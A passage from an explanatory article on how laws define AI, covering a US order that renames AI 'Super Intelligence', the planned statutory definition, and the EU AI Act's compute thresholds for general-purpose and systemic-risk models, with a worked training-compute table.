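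The order changes little for most companies. The law firm Arnold & Porter says that it places no duties on private parties, has no penalties and amends no statute, and that agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. But agencies are no longer supposed to acknowledge the old terms where the order applies, so the firm advises companies to choose terms carefully when writing to the government. A company applying for a grant might have to write "Super Intelligence" in its proposal and "artificial intelligence" when it cites the law behind the grant.

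A new definition could matter much more. Trump gave his science and technology adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to send him draft legislation defining "Super Intelligence" for federal law. The draft must assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the current one. In early November, Arnold & Porter still described the draft as something to watch for and noted that the order doesn't specify whether it will be made public. The draft would have no legal force by itself, because only Congress can change the statute.

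The adviser will have a difficult choice between a narrow definition and a broad one. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump mandates 'super intelligence' replace 'AI' in US government*, the definition is supposed to reflect the "continuously advancing technological frontier". If it covered only the most advanced systems, a research programme for "artificial intelligence" might stop covering a small model that detects crop disease. A system's legal status could also change just because newer models had overtaken it. A broad definition would avoid both problems, but "Super Intelligence" would then still include very simple software.

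Congress could use different terms for different purposes. A broad definition suits a law about research grants, while a law about dangerous abilities needs a measure of danger. Trump and the leaders of six technology companies took roughly the second approach in the voluntary accord they signed the same day. Despite its title, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for controls and audits at every company that trains and deploys "frontier models". The accord would not require a company to audit a film-recommendation program, even though the order counts such a program as "Super Intelligence".

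### General-purpose models in EU law

The European Union's AI Act applies special rules to "general-purpose AI models" without defining AGI. To count as one, a model must show "significant generality", competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and be suitable for use in many other products. It doesn't need human-level ability. A language model that writes mediocre letters, summaries and computer programs can qualify, but AlphaFold would not, however accurately it predicts protein structures.

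"Significant generality" is vague, so the European Commission added a rough numerical test in its guidelines of July 2025. It will generally treat a model as general-purpose if developers used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it and it can produce text, speech, or images or video from a written description. The test is only indicative, so a chess program trained with far more computing could still fall outside the category because it does only one thing.

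The AI Act itself sets a higher threshold for general-purpose models that could cause harm on a large scale. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must then assess and reduce that risk, test the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Providers can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission can decide that a model below it does.

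Developers can estimate the computing for a typical language model with a simple formula:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. The factor of 6 is approximate and covers the arithmetic for making each prediction and then adjusting the model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Position under the thresholds |
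|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²² | Below both |
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | Probably general-purpose, no presumption of systemic risk |
| 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Presumed to pose a systemic risk |

The two larger models might have very similar abilities, but only one crosses the higher threshold. But such a rule lets a company work out its duties before it starts training. Nobody has to convene experts to decide whether the model is an AGI, and the company can't escape its duties by saying that it isn't.

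However, computing is an imperfect guide to ability, and becomes a worse one as methods improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues used, a model that needed 2 × 10²⁵ operations could be matched a year later with about 7 × 10²⁴. The new model would be just as capable and potentially just as dangerous, but the presumption of systemic risk would not apply to it. The Commission can adjust the thresholds to account for such improvements, but it would have to keep doing so.

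Training compute also doesn't account for changes made after training. For example, a different harness greatly raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without further training. A patchwork AGI would be even harder to capture, because every model in the network could stay below 10²⁵ operations. The Commission could designate an individual model it thought was dangerous, but it might not find any single model remarkable.
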